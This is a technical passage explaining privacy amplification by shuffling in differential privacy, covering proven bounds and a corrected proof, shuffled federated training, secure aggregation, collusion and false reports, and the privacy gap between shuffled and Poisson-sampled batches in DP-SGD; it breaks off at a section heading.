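This version treats the target's label as certain, although the target's report is noisy too. For any two inputs, an ε₀-private randomizer is equivalent to randomized response on one bit followed by further processing. The labels can refer to the outcome of that bit, so the target's label is correct only with probability e^ε₀/(e^ε₀ + 1). If Δ is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, the final comparison is

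(A + Δ, C − A + 1 − Δ) against (A + 1 − Δ, C − A + Δ).

The problem now depends only on n and ε₀. The reduction still holds if the analyst chooses each randomizer after seeing earlier reports, because every choice has the same mixture weights.

The target moves one count by at most 1, while that count varies randomly by about ½√(n·e^(−ε₀)). The resulting ε therefore grows like e^(ε₀/2)/√n. Feldman and colleagues' closed form is

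ε ≤ log(1 + ((e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)) · (8√(e^ε₀·log(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)),

and it holds when ε₀ ≤ log(n/(16·log(2/δ))).

The method also covers randomizers with a small failure probability δ₀. It replaces each with a nearby randomizer that has none, which adds about nδ₀ to the final δ for n people. For a million people and a final δ near 10⁻⁶, each device's δ₀ has to be around 10⁻¹² or smaller.

### The 2022 formula and its correction

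The two distributions R_x₀ and R_x₁ usually overlap, and only the parts that differ can give the target away. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2022), in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy*, therefore clone only those parts. This raises the probability of a clone from e^(−ε₀) to 2/(e^ε₀ + 1), nearly twice as much when ε₀ is large. It is also the share of people who report a coin flip in a yes/no survey. The new closed form is

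ε ≤ log(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1) · (4√(2·log(4/δ))/√((e^ε₀ + 1)n) + 4/n)),

for ε₀ ≤ log(n/(8·log(2/δ)) − 1).

They first stated this for every ε₀-private randomizer, but the proof had an error. In the new decomposition, the target can also receive the leftover label, 2. Someone generating the reports from the labels then has to decide whether the target is among the people labelled 2, and the correct probability depends on the target's data. For example, if the list has more 0s than 1s, the target is more likely to be labelled 2 when the target's data is x₁.

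The problem doesn't arise for randomizers that never give the target a leftover label. These include randomized response with any number of options, Chrome's RAPPOR randomizer, and random mixtures of randomizers in this class. The stronger 2022 formula still holds for them, but only the 2020 formula has a valid proof for randomizers in general. Feldman and colleagues conjecture that the 2022 formula is also true in general.

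| Theorem | Growth of ε for ε₀ above 1 | Randomizers may depend on earlier reports | Covers δ₀ above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erlingsson and colleagues, 2018 | e^(3ε₀) | Yes | No |
| Balle and colleagues, 2019 | e^(ε₀) | No | No |
| Feldman and colleagues, 2020 | e^(ε₀/2) | Yes | Yes, for δ₀ far below 1/n |
| Feldman and colleagues, 2022 | e^(ε₀/2) | Yes, within the restricted class | No |

At δ = 10⁻⁶, the two later formulas give:

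| People | ε₀ | ε, 2020 formula, any randomizer | ε, 2022 formula, restricted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Framework and Efficient Computation for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling*, found the error from the 2022 proof in several later papers, published both before and after the October 2023 correction. They consider the results of the variation-ratio framework invalid because they rely on the faulty step. This framework sharpens the bound by measuring how much of R_x₀ and R_x₁ differs for each specific randomizer. They also list among the affected papers *A Generalized Shuffle Framework for Privacy Amplification* (Chen, Cao and Ge, 2023), which lets each person have a different ε₀ and δ₀.

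### Closed forms and exact counts

The closed forms are easy to use, but they overstate ε considerably. Take 10,000 people with ε₀ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Calculation | ε |
|---|---|
| 2020 closed form | 0.50 |
| Normal approximation to the same counts | about 0.15 |
| 2022 closed form | 0.40 |
| Normal approximation to the same counts | about 0.11 |
| Normal approximation for one-bit reports | 0.084 |

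Simplifying the binomial probabilities into a formula loosens the bound by a factor of more than three, while replacing the actual randomizer with clones loosens it by less than a factor of two, at least for one-bit reports.

An engineer can avoid the larger loss by numerically computing δ from the two pairs of counts. Feldman and colleagues report that this takes about a minute on a laptop for a million people and one value of ε₀. They also computed lower bounds from specific randomizers and found that the earlier numerical upper bounds were typically within a factor of two of these lower bounds.

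Apple and Google used amplification by shuffling in the private analytics for their Covid-19 exposure notifications. The same bounds apply to systems that reveal only the sum of the reports, such as Prio, since anyone with the shuffled reports could compute that sum.

### Where amplification stops

The target has about n·e^(−ε₀) clones on average, so the probability of having none is about exp(−n·e^(−ε₀)). With no clones, only the target's own noise protects its report. If the probability of this is well above δ, then δ doesn't cover this case, so amplification needs n·e^(−ε₀) to be at least roughly log(1/δ), which is about 14 clones at δ = 10⁻⁶.

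By this estimate, shuffling stops helping at ε₀ ≈ 11.2 for a million people and at ε₀ ≈ 6.6 for 10,000. The closed forms stop applying at smaller ε₀. The 2020 formula is valid up to 8.4 for a million people and 3.8 for 10,000, and the 2022 formula up to 9.1 and 4.4. Feldman and colleagues give numerical evidence that no amplification remains once log(1/δ) is of order n·e^(−ε₀), so a better proof wouldn't extend the range by much.

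In *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy*, Shvets (2026) studies yes/no surveys at the boundary, where the local noise shrinks as the number of participants n grows, with e^ε₀ = n/λ for a fixed λ. About λ people then give a false answer, however large n is. Suppose everyone except the target has the true answer "no". If the target's true answer is also "no", the shuffled list contains no "yes" with probability about e^(−λ). When n is large, an observer who sees such a list can be almost certain that the target's true answer is "no".

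For any fixed ε, δ then can't fall below e^(−λ) in the limit. Reaching δ = 10⁻⁶ requires λ to be at least 13.8, the same threshold as in the clone argument. Shvets proves that the whole curve of δ against ε approaches a fixed limit, with error shrinking like 1/n. More participants don't improve privacy at this boundary, because each adds correspondingly less noise.

### Repeated rounds

Surveys are often repeated, and training on shuffled reports may take thousands of rounds. As with DP-SGD, Rényi bounds give a tighter limit on the total privacy loss than adding up a separate ε and δ for each round.

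Feldman and colleagues prove that for ε₀ ≥ 1 the Rényi divergence of order a is at most c·a·e^ε₀/n, for some constant c and orders up to n/(32ε₀·e^ε₀). This result still holds after the correction and applies to all ε₀-private randomizers. The Rényi version of the first theorem grew like e^(6ε₀). A later bound by Girgis and colleagues grew like e^(2ε₀) but applied only for ε₀ up to about log(n)/5, which is 2.8 for a million people. Girgis and colleagues also proved that no general bound can grow more slowly than e^ε₀, so only the constant can be improved.

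Because the constant c isn't specified, this result describes the growth rate but can't be used to certify a particular system. An engineer can calculate an actual ε by computing the Rényi divergence between the two pairs of counts, multiplying it by the number of rounds and converting the total. Koskela and colleagues used the same pairs in their Fourier accountant instead. Both approaches work because the distributions of these two pairs bound the privacy loss for every possible dataset and randomizer.

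Suppose 10,000 people answer 100 shuffled surveys, each with ε₀ = 2. Applying the 2020 formula to each survey at δ = 10⁻⁸ and adding up the results gives ε ≈ 55 at δ = 10⁻⁶, while a normal approximation to the combined counts gives ε ≈ 1.8.

### The best decomposition

The clone method became the usual tool partly because a computer could evaluate its bounds, while the blanket bound was available only through loose inequalities. Su and colleagues show that the blanket method is stronger.

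They consider every way of splitting other people's reports into parts shared with the target and a personal remainder, provided that the target's report never falls into the remainder. The shared parts have to fit inside everyone's distribution, so their combined probability for a message y can't exceed R_x(y) for any x. It is therefore at most b(y), the amount the blanket uses. Any other split can be turned into the blanket by further processing, so no bound of this type can be lower than the blanket's.

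To compute the blanket bound, they rewrite the random number of terms as a fixed number. Let G be L/γ with probability γ and zero otherwise. Then

δ ≤ (1/n) · E[max(0, G₁ + … + Gₙ)].

For common randomizers on categorical data, G takes at most five values. The program rounds these values up to a grid so that it never understates δ, uses the fast Fourier transform to find the distribution of their sum, and averages the sum's positive part. A full curve takes about 30 seconds, while the clone software takes about five minutes. In Su and colleagues' experiments, ε was at least 10% lower than with earlier bounds, and up to 50% lower when ε₀ was large and n was small.

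The gain is especially clear when a report answers several questions. Suppose each person answers four yes/no questions with ε₀ = 1 each, for a total ε₀ of 4. The blanket mass is 0.54 for one question and 0.54⁴, or about 8.4%, for all four. The clone argument uses only the total ε₀ and gives a clone probability of e^(−4), or 1.8%. Among 10,000 people, that is about 840 blanket reports and 180 clones. If each person instead answers one randomly assigned question with the full ε₀, the blanket for the whole survey is a weighted mixture of the blankets for the separate questions.

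Su and colleagues also find lower bounds by computing the exact δ for datasets in which everyone except the target has the same data. The upper and lower bounds are generally close. Su and colleagues suggest that such datasets may be the worst case for many randomizers, which would make the computed δ the exact privacy guarantee, but no one has proved this.

Shvets proves that for yes/no questions near the limit of amplification, the most revealing population at ε = 0 is evenly split between "yes" and "no", so uniform datasets are not always the worst case.

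In a mixed population, treating each report as an independent draw from the population's average distribution can also understate the privacy loss. This method counts the variation in people's true answers as noise, but the definition of differential privacy assumes that the observer may know everyone else's answer. In an example with three possible messages, Shvets finds that the method makes μ², the squared parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, 20% to 31% too small.

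### Gaussian noise and other randomizers without a finite ε₀

Gaussian noise has no finite ε₀, because its privacy loss has no upper limit. The theorem for randomizers with a positive δ₀ does apply, but gives a weak result. Suppose a million people each report a number between 0 and 1 after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. At δ₀ = 10⁻¹², one report has ε₀ ≈ 7.2. If the constants are the same as in the 2020 formula, the shuffled reports have an ε of roughly 0.8.

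The blanket doesn't need a finite ε₀. In this example, b(y) is the height at y of the lower of two bell curves centred at 0 and 1, and γ is 62%. Most reports could therefore have come from anyone, and outputs that rule out some inputs are rare.

Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*, use the fact that the blanket bound depends on a sum of many independent terms, which is close to normal for large n. To leading order, the bound then depends on the randomizer only through one number, the shuffle index χ. Their definition simplifies to

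1/χ² = the sum over y of (R_x(y) − R_x′(y))²/b(y),

for the pair x and x′ that makes it largest, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outputs. The formula gives extra weight to differences at messages that the blanket rarely produces. When δ is a constant divided by n, the bound on ε is approximately

ε ≈ (1/χ)·√(log(n)/n),

so a larger χ means stronger privacy.

Two randomizers with the same ε₀ can have very different values of the shuffle index χ. For randomized response with k options, χ² = (e^ε₀ + k − 1)/(2(e^ε₀ − 1)²). At ε₀ = 2, χ is 0.32 for two options and 1.14 for a hundred, so the leading estimate of ε is 3.6 times lower with a hundred options. Comparing ε₀ alone can therefore mislead an engineer who is choosing a randomizer for a shuffled system.

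Takagi and Liew obtain a lower bound on ε from the same formula by replacing b(y) with the distribution of reports from people who all have the same data. For randomized response with three or more options, the two bounds agree in the limit, so the blanket analysis gives the right leading constant. For Laplace and Gaussian noise they differ, but by less as the noise increases. With very little noise, the upper bound on ε is about 1.4 times the lower one.

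In the Gaussian example, the two indices are about 0.58 and 0.76. Takagi and Liew's more precise formula gives an ε between 0.0038 and 0.0050 at δ = 10⁻⁶, so the general theorem's rough figure of 0.8 is more than 150 times too high. Without shuffling, one report has ε ≈ 4.9 at the same δ.

These are large-n estimates. To certify a system with a given number of people, Takagi and Liew compute the blanket bound with a Fourier method that keeps the relative error below a chosen level and runs in time nearly proportional to n. Unlike Su and colleagues' analysis, theirs doesn't assume a finite ε₀. It requires some regularity conditions, which an engineer can often meet by cutting off the randomizer's most extreme outputs.

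## Training a model from shuffled reports

In federated training with shuffling, each device adds its own noise, so nobody has to trust the server to do it. Shuffled training needs much less noise than local differential privacy for the same guarantee. It usually needs more noise than training with a trusted server or secure aggregation, because every noisy update still reaches the server as a separate message.

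### One round of shuffled training

Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited*, trained neural networks from shuffled gradients. A gradient here is a vector with d coordinates, one for each parameter of the model. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model to the participating devices. Each device computes its gradient and clips it to length C.
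2. The device stretches the clipped gradient to length exactly C, so that the length reveals nothing. If the clipped length was c, the device keeps the direction with probability ½ + c/(2C) and reverses it otherwise. The average result is the clipped gradient.
3. The device draws a random direction v. One of v and −v points to the same side as the stretched gradient. The device reports that one with probability e^ε₀/(e^ε₀ + 1) and the other one otherwise.
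4. The shuffler removes the senders' names and mixes the reports.
5. The server averages the reports, multiplies the average by a constant that corrects for the randomisation, and updates the model.
6. An accountant applies an amplification theorem to the round and adds up the privacy loss over all rounds.

The third step applies randomized response to a single bit, so each report is ε₀-private however many parameters the model has. With federated averaging, a device would clip and randomize its whole update, and the guarantee would cover everything the person contributed. In the experiments below, each simulated person holds one training image, so a guarantee for one image is also a guarantee for the person.

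### Why long gradients are expensive

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. Its component along the gradient is typically about 1/√d. To compensate, the server has to multiply the average report by about

1.25·√d·C·(e^ε₀ + 1)/(e^ε₀ − 1).

For a network with 13,170 parameters and ε₀ = 1.9, this factor is 194C. Each report therefore counts as a vector 194 times as long as the longest clipped gradient, and nearly all of it is noise. Averaging 10,000 reports reduces the length of the noise to 1.9C, which is as much as a trusted server would add with a noise multiplier of 169. Training can still work because the noise spreads over all 13,170 coordinates and partly cancels over many rounds.

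A larger ε₀ hardly helps this randomizer, since the report carries only one bit about the gradient. Other randomizers use a larger ε₀ to pick directions closer to the gradient, but they also have a limit. Girgis, Data and colleagues (2020), in *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning*, prove that for n people and updates of length at most C, the squared error of any such average is at least of order

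C²·d/(n·min(ε₀, ε₀²)),

until it reaches C², the error of always answering zero. Once ε₀ is above 1, a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many people or an ε₀ ten times as large. Shuffling stops amplifying privacy when ε₀ gets close to ln n, so ε₀ can't keep growing with the model.

Compression reduces the traffic but not this error. The gradient of the network above takes about 53 kilobytes at 32 bits per coordinate. In Erlingsson and colleagues' method, the direction v is random and doesn't depend on the data, so a device can send just one bit for the sign and a 128-bit seed from which the server regenerates v.

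Girgis and colleagues need only log₂d + 1 bits per report, or about 15 here, when devices clip each coordinate separately. Each device picks one coordinate at random and sends its index with a noisy sign. When devices clip the ordinary (Euclidean) length instead, the method needs about 2.4 bits per coordinate. In both cases the error is of the same order as with uncompressed reports. They also prove that with fewer than log₂d bits per report, a server that decodes each report separately and averages the results can do no better than always answering zero.

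### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Erlingsson and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). To get large batches, they had each simulated person send two or five independent reports, and their privacy accounting treated these as if they came from different people. They expected a batch of the same size with one report per person to behave similarly. For CIFAR-10, they pretrained the network on CIFAR-100 and trained only its last layer privately.

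In *Renyi Differential Privacy of the Subsampled Shuffle Model in Distributed Learning*, Girgis, Data and Diggavi (2021) repeated the MNIST experiment with better privacy accounting. They bounded the Rényi divergence of a round in which the server picks clients at random and the shuffler mixes their reports. In the table, n is the number of people in the dataset.

| Experiment | n | Reports per step | ε₀ per report | Final ε | Accuracy |
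|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlingsson and colleagues, MNIST | 60,000 | 4,000 | 1.9 | 5 | 85.8% |
| Same | 60,000 | 4,000 | 1.9 | 10 | 92.0% |
| Same, larger batch | 60,000 | 10,000 | 1.9 | 18 | 93.9% |
| Erlingsson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1.8 | 5 | 59.8% |
| Same, larger batch | 50,000 | 25,000 | 1.8 | 18 | 66.6% |
| Girgis and colleagues, MNIST, each coordinate clipped | 60,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 80% |
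| Same | 60,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.91 | 90% |
| Girgis and colleagues, MNIST, length clipped | 60,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 3 | 81.2% |
| Same | 60,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 5.8 | 89.7% |

Without privacy, both MNIST networks reach 99%, and the CIFAR-10 network reaches 86% when all its layers are trained.

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues got better results with a trusted server, reaching 95% accuracy on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. Their CIFAR-10 model also used early layers trained on CIFAR-100. The shuffled results protect against replacing one record with another, which can double ε compared with adding or removing a record. Doubling doesn't explain the difference between ε = 2 and ε = 18.

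Loose accounting explains part of it. Erlingsson and colleagues used strong composition and called the resulting ε a loose upper bound. Girgis and colleagues calculated that strong composition would have given ε = 4.82 instead of 2.91 for their run that reached 90%, and 18.3 instead of 5.8 for the run that reached 89.7%.

Even their improved upper bound may be far above the true value. They also prove a lower bound on the Rényi divergence, whose main term is smaller than the upper bound's by a factor of 8e^ε₀, or 36 at ε₀ = 1.5. Since ε grows roughly with the square root of the main term, the run with ε = 2.91 could have a true ε of about 0.5.

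Two of the assumptions could fail on real phones. The accounting assumes that clients are sampled at random, but phones aren't available at random. It also assumes that the server doesn't know which steps each person takes part in. In the run with 10,000 reports per step, each person takes part in about a sixth of the steps, and ε would be roughly two and a half times as large if the server knew which ones.

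The other assumption is that the senders stay anonymous. Over 200 passes, each person sends about 200 reports, all with ε₀ = 1.5. If someone linked all of a person's reports to them, basic composition would give a local guarantee of only ε = 300. The local guarantee that Erlingsson and colleagues quote covers a single pass. It assumes that every pass has a separate shuffler and that an attacker can watch only one of them.

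### Better randomizers for averaging vectors

Engineers have usually taken a randomizer designed for the local model and added a shuffler. Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation*, show that this loses accuracy. PrivUnit, the randomizer in Girgis and colleagues' second MNIST experiment, is optimal under local privacy, but after shuffling its squared error is at least π/2 times the best possible (57% higher) in the limit of strong privacy and many dimensions. Shvets (2026), in *Growing Alphabets in Canonical Shuffle Experiments*, reports a similar result for estimating how common different answers are. When the privacy budget is small, it is better for a random fraction of people to send an informative report and for the rest to send the same empty message.

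Takagi and Liew's randomizer also has each device send pure Gaussian noise with probability γ. Otherwise, the device sends its vector plus Gaussian noise. The server averages the reports and divides by 1 − γ.

The experiments measured averaging error and did not train a model. In one test, 1,000 people held vectors of length at most 1. About 95% of the reports were pure noise, with a standard deviation of 4.6 in each coordinate. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the privacy was almost the same as that of a trusted server adding Gaussian noise with the same error, for which the exact Gaussian formula gives an ε of about 0.0005. The match was already close with 100 people.

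However, each coordinate of the average was off by 3.16, more than three times the length of any input vector, so a single average is useless. If everyone repeated the procedure 10,000 times and the server averaged the results, the error would fall to 0.03. If the privacy losses added up as they do for Gaussian noise, the total ε would be about 0.1. Takagi and Liew expect repeated rounds to compose nearly this well but have not proved it.

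### Why one message is not enough for an accurate sum

A single round with ε near 1 should need very little noise. With one message per person, this isn't possible even if everyone reports only one number. Suppose n people each hold a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants the sum. A trusted server can add noise whose size doesn't depend on n. Balle and colleagues prove that any one-message shuffle protocol has a squared error of at least order n^(1/3), and they give a protocol that achieves it:

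1. Each device rounds its number at random to a neighbouring multiple of 1/k, so that the average result is correct.
2. With a small probability the device replaces the result with a random multiple of 1/k.
3. The shuffler mixes the reports, and the analyst adds them up and corrects for the random replacements.

A larger k reduces the rounding error but requires more random reports. Rounding adds a squared error of at most 1/(4k²) per person, or n/(4k²) in total. Hiding a person's report requires a certain number of random reports for each of the k + 1 possible values, and that number depends on ε and δ but not on n. The total number of random reports is therefore proportional to k, and so is the squared error they add. The sum of the two errors is smallest when k is about n^(1/3), which makes both errors of order n^(1/3).

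The lower bound comes from the same conflict. An accurate report must be close to the person's true number. But such a report stands out unless people with very different numbers sometimes report the same value, and their reports add error.

The standard deviation of the error grows like n^(1/6). With a thousand times as many people, it grows by a factor of about 3, compared with about 32 in the local model and no growth with a trusted server.

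The problem is worse for d-dimensional vectors. Takagi and Liew cite a lower bound which implies that, for constant ε, the squared error of a one-message sum is at least of order d·n^(d/(d+2)). This is n^(1/3) again when d = 1, but for a gradient with thousands of coordinates the exponent is almost 1, so the error grows with n about as fast as in the local model. Takagi and Liew's own result is consistent with this bound because it concerns rounds with an ε so small that a trusted server would also have to add noise of order √n.

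People can avoid the n^(1/3) limit by sending several messages each. In the protocol of Cheu and colleagues described earlier, each person sends about √n one-bit messages, and the error of the sum doesn't grow with n, apart from logarithmic factors. A method by Ishai and colleagues, which Balle and colleagues mention, combines shuffling with secret sharing. Each device splits its number into random shares that add up to it modulo a large number. For example, 7 could become 42, 88 and 77, which add up to 207, or 7 modulo 100. With enough shares from each device, the shuffled list looks random and reveals only the total. The devices can add noise to their numbers before splitting them, so the total has the same noise as if a trusted server had added it.

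### Secure aggregation with distributed noise

Secure aggregation also reveals only the total, without a shuffler. To give the total Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, each of n devices adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ²C²/n. The variances add up to σ²C², so the total is as noisy as if a trusted server had added the noise.

With 6,500 devices and σ = 7, as in many of the Gboard runs, each device would add noise with standard deviation 7C/√6,500 ≈ 0.087C to each coordinate. Shuffled reports with so little noise would give almost no privacy. Two opposite updates of length C are 2C apart, or 23 standard deviations, so the server could easily tell which of the two a person had sent. Secure aggregation prevents this because the server never sees individual reports. The randomizer from the first experiments, by contrast, adds too much noise. With 6,500 reports, it adds as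 much as a trusted server with σ ≈ 100, even when ε₀ is infinite.

The cryptography works with integers modulo M, so devices can't use ordinary Gaussian noise, which is continuous. Each device scales its clipped update and rounds it to integers. It can then add discrete Gaussian noise, which takes each integer value z with probability proportional to exp(−z²/(2s²)). The sum of several such draws differs from a discrete Gaussian, but the difference is tiny unless s is very small. The privacy analysis has to account for this difference and for the slight increase in sensitivity from rounding. M also has to be large enough that the noisy total rarely wraps around.

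An earlier method, cpSGD, instead uses binomial noise, distributed like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. According to Girgis and colleagues, each device in cpSGD sends on the order of log(1 + dε²/n) bits per coordinate, plus a term that grows extremely slowly. The message size therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas some shuffled reports need only log₂d + 1 bits in total. For training at moderate ε, secure aggregation needs less noise than shuffling but larger messages.

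### Who does the shuffling

Prochlo's shuffler ran in a trusted execution environment. If a program there moves each report directly to its new position, an operator who watches which memory addresses it uses can reconstruct the permutation, even though the memory is encrypted. Prochlo therefore used oblivious shuffling, in which the pattern of memory access doesn't reveal the order.

Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2026), in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model*, point out that this protects only the external memory. Attackers can also observe the processor's internal memory or which branches of the program run. Their algorithms, which count answers rather than average gradients, extend the differential privacy guarantee to everything such an attacker can observe. For 100 million people and 100 million possible answers, the algorithms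 take at most 16 hours on Intel hardware. Computing the noisy counts directly would take about 270 days, because the program would have to go through the whole memory for every report to hide which count it was changing.

A mix network, the chain of relay servers described earlier, needs no special hardware. Erlingsson and colleagues note that networks built for fast messaging are poorly suited to this use, because the relays must wait to collect a large batch.

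The devices themselves can also mix the reports. Each device encrypts its report for the server and passes it to a random neighbour, which passes it on in the same way. After enough steps of this random walk, the server can learn little about where a report came from by looking at which device delivered it. The number of steps needed grows only like log n in a well-connected network, but in a poorly connected one the reports may stay near the devices that created them for a long time. An observer who can watch all the traffic can still follow a report.

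Some protocols amplify privacy without a shuffler. Some systems reveal only the sum of the reports, for example, while in random check-ins each phone secretly picks its training round at random. Random check-ins protect the phone's data from people who see only the resulting models, but if the phone sends its update directly to a server, the server's operator learns the round.

### Colluding participants and dropouts

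As with fake accounts in a survey, only the honest participants' reports count towards the guarantee if the server colludes with the others. Take 10,000 reports with ε₀ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and put the number of honest participants in place of n in the 2020 formula by Feldman and colleagues:

| Honest participants out of 10,000 | ε for one round |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.65 |
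| 2,000 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2 (formula no longer applies) |

The loss is gradual at first because ε scales roughly as 1/√n. The formula requires at least about 1,700 honest participants here, and with fewer, only the local guarantee is certain.

Murakami and colleagues repeat a more alarming example, with 600,000 users and δ = 10⁻¹², in which 10% malicious users raise ε from 1 to 7.2. The jump probably comes from the limited range of the 2020 formula, not from a real collapse in privacy. At this δ, the formula applies up to ε₀ = 7.19 for 600,000 users but only up to 7.08 for the 540,000 honest ones. A randomizer with ε₀ between these values would lose its proved amplification even though the number of honest users had fallen by only a tenth.

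To plan for collusion, engineers have to guess how many participants are honest. Murakami and colleagues cite estimates of the share of fake accounts on X ranging from 11% to 43%, and report that planning for 50% can quadruple the squared error.

Dropouts weaken privacy in a shuffled round because each remaining report is mixed with fewer others. With secure aggregation, they also reduce the total noise, since each device adds a share of it. If a third of the devices drop out, the noise's standard deviation σ falls from a planned 7 to 5.7. Colluding devices have the same effect, because the server can subtract the noise they added. To keep σ at 7 even if half the devices drop out or collude, each device has to add noise with twice the variance. If none of them do, σ is 41% larger than necessary.

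In the augmented shuffle model, the shuffler adds the randomness. In one protocol, the devices send encrypted answers without noise, and the shuffler discards some of them at random and adds dummy answers. A person's privacy then doesn't depend on the other participants, so their collusion doesn't increase ε. But people have to trust the shuffler to add the dummies and keep secret which answers they are, so Murakami and colleagues run the shuffler in protected hardware.

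### False reports

Participants can also damage the model by sending false reports. Local noise makes this easier because the server must scale up every report to correct for the noise. In the example with 13,170 parameters, each scaled report is a vector of length 194C. Honest reports point in nearly random directions and largely cancel, but attackers can all report the same direction. If 52 of 10,000 participants do this, they can move the average by C, as much as all the honest participants together could. A smaller ε₀ requires a larger correction, which gives each attacker more influence.

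The compressed format limits this attack because the attacker has to find a seed that generates a suitable direction. Even after trying a trillion seeds, they could expect a push of only about 12C per report in the direction they want, compared with 194C if they could choose the direction freely.

With secure aggregation, the server doesn't scale up the updates, but it also can't see them individually, so a device could skip the clipping and send an enormous vector. If devices have to prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough, each attacker can change the sum by only about C.

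## Shuffled batches and the sampling assumption

Abadi and colleagues trained on shuffled batches in 2016, although their proof assumed independent (Poisson) sampling. Most later software did the same, and researchers usually treated the difference as negligible. In 2024, researchers at Google showed that it isn't. With little noise, the true ε of shuffled batches can be more than ten times the ε that the Poisson calculation gives. (Shuffling here means reordering the training data before cutting it into batches, not mixing people's reports.)

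Engineers had practical reasons to shuffle. Poisson sampling needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data doesn't fit in memory. It also produces batches of varying size, but Google's TPUs require inputs of a fixed shape, and common software libraries recompile the training program whenever the shape changes.

### Why fixed batch sizes leak

Suppose a program shuffles four examples and splits them into two batches of two. If an observer is looking for one example, the target, and learns that the first batch holds two of the others, the observer knows that the target is in the second. Poisson sampling prevents this inference because it selects each example for a batch independently of the others.

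Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, study the effect in a simplified mechanism called adaptive batch linear queries. At each step an analyst picks a function, possibly based on all earlier outputs, that turns every example into a vector of length at most 1. The mechanism releases the sum of the vectors in the current batch, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. DP-SGD is the case where the function computes the clipped gradient divided by the clipping bound C.

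Removing an example would change the batch sizes, so they replace the target with a blank record that always contributes zero. Their test case has one number per example. Every other example contributes −1, and the target contributes +1. With T batches of size b in a single pass, the total is −b in every batch without the target. In the target's batch it is −b + 2, or −b + 1 if the target is blank. After adding b to every total, the observer has to distinguish two distributions over lists of T numbers:

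- with the target, P = the average over t of N(2eₜ, σ²I);
- with the blank, Q = the average over t of N(eₜ, σ²I).

Here eₜ is a list with 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere, and I means that the noise in each position is independent. The blank also changes a total, because its batch contains one fewer −1 than the others. Under Poisson sampling the blank doesn't change any total. The observer compares pure noise with a run in which each total independently has a 1/T chance of being 1 higher.

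Take σ = 0.5, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and let the observer check whether any of the T numbers exceeds 4.25. This happens with probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ if the target is present and 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ if it is blank. The definition of differential privacy then requires

3.4 × 10⁻⁶ ≤ e^ε · 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ + 10⁻⁶,

so ε has to be at least 10.99. The chance that noise alone lifts any of the other 9,999 numbers this high is only about 10⁻¹³. In the rare outputs that determine δ, the observer therefore knows which batch held the target, and the random order provides almost no protection. Processing the data in a fixed, known order gives ε = 10.997.

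With Poisson sampling, the observer doesn't know which steps use a given record. The sampling formula with q = 1/10,000 reduces ε from 11 to about 1.9, close to the accountant's 1.96. The table gives Chua and colleagues' bounds for one pass over the data and the ε for a fixed order.

| Steps | σ | δ | Poisson, ε at most | Shuffled, ε at least | Fixed order, ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.96 | 10.99 | 11.0 |
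| 10,000 | 1.3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.031 | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.61 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.092 | 0.83 | 3.2 |

The gap in δ can be even larger. At σ = 0.4, ε = 4 and 10,000 steps, δ is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for Poisson sampling but at least 0.226 for shuffled batches.

At σ = 1.3, shuffling may still give much better privacy than a fixed order, but these figures are only lower bounds on ε. Chua and colleagues conjecture that their test case is the worst possible, which would make exact accounting feasible. They reason that the other examples reveal the most when they point in exactly the opposite direction to the target. If clipping allowed the others to contribute −L for a very large L, the target's batch would always stand out and shuffling would give no protection. At L = 1 the effect is weaker, but it is still strong when the noise is low.

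### Several passes over the data

Training usually takes many passes over the data, which may keep the same order or be reshuffled before each pass. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extend the lower bounds to both cases in *Scalable DP-SGD*.

If every pass uses the same order, the target is always in the same position, and the observer can average the passes. In the test case, E passes at noise σ reveal exactly as much as one pass at noise σ/√E. Four passes of 10,000 steps at σ = 1 therefore have the same lower bound as the single pass above, ε ≥ 10.99 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The Poisson calculation for the same 40,000 steps gives an ε below 0.7.

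When the data is reshuffled before each pass, the observer has to find the target again every time. Chua and colleagues get a lower bound for this case by keeping only the largest total from each pass, sorting it into bins and combining the passes with a Fourier accountant. They find that at ε = 5, shuffled batches still need significantly more noise than Poisson sampling, over both one and five passes of their dataset.

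The theorems on amplification by shuffling are too weak to give a useful upper bound on ε here, though they could in principle supply one if each noisy step is treated as one person's report. In Chua and colleagues' one-pass setting, once batches contained 2,048 examples or more, the best available bound was no better than the one obtained by assuming a fixed order.

### The audit of published settings

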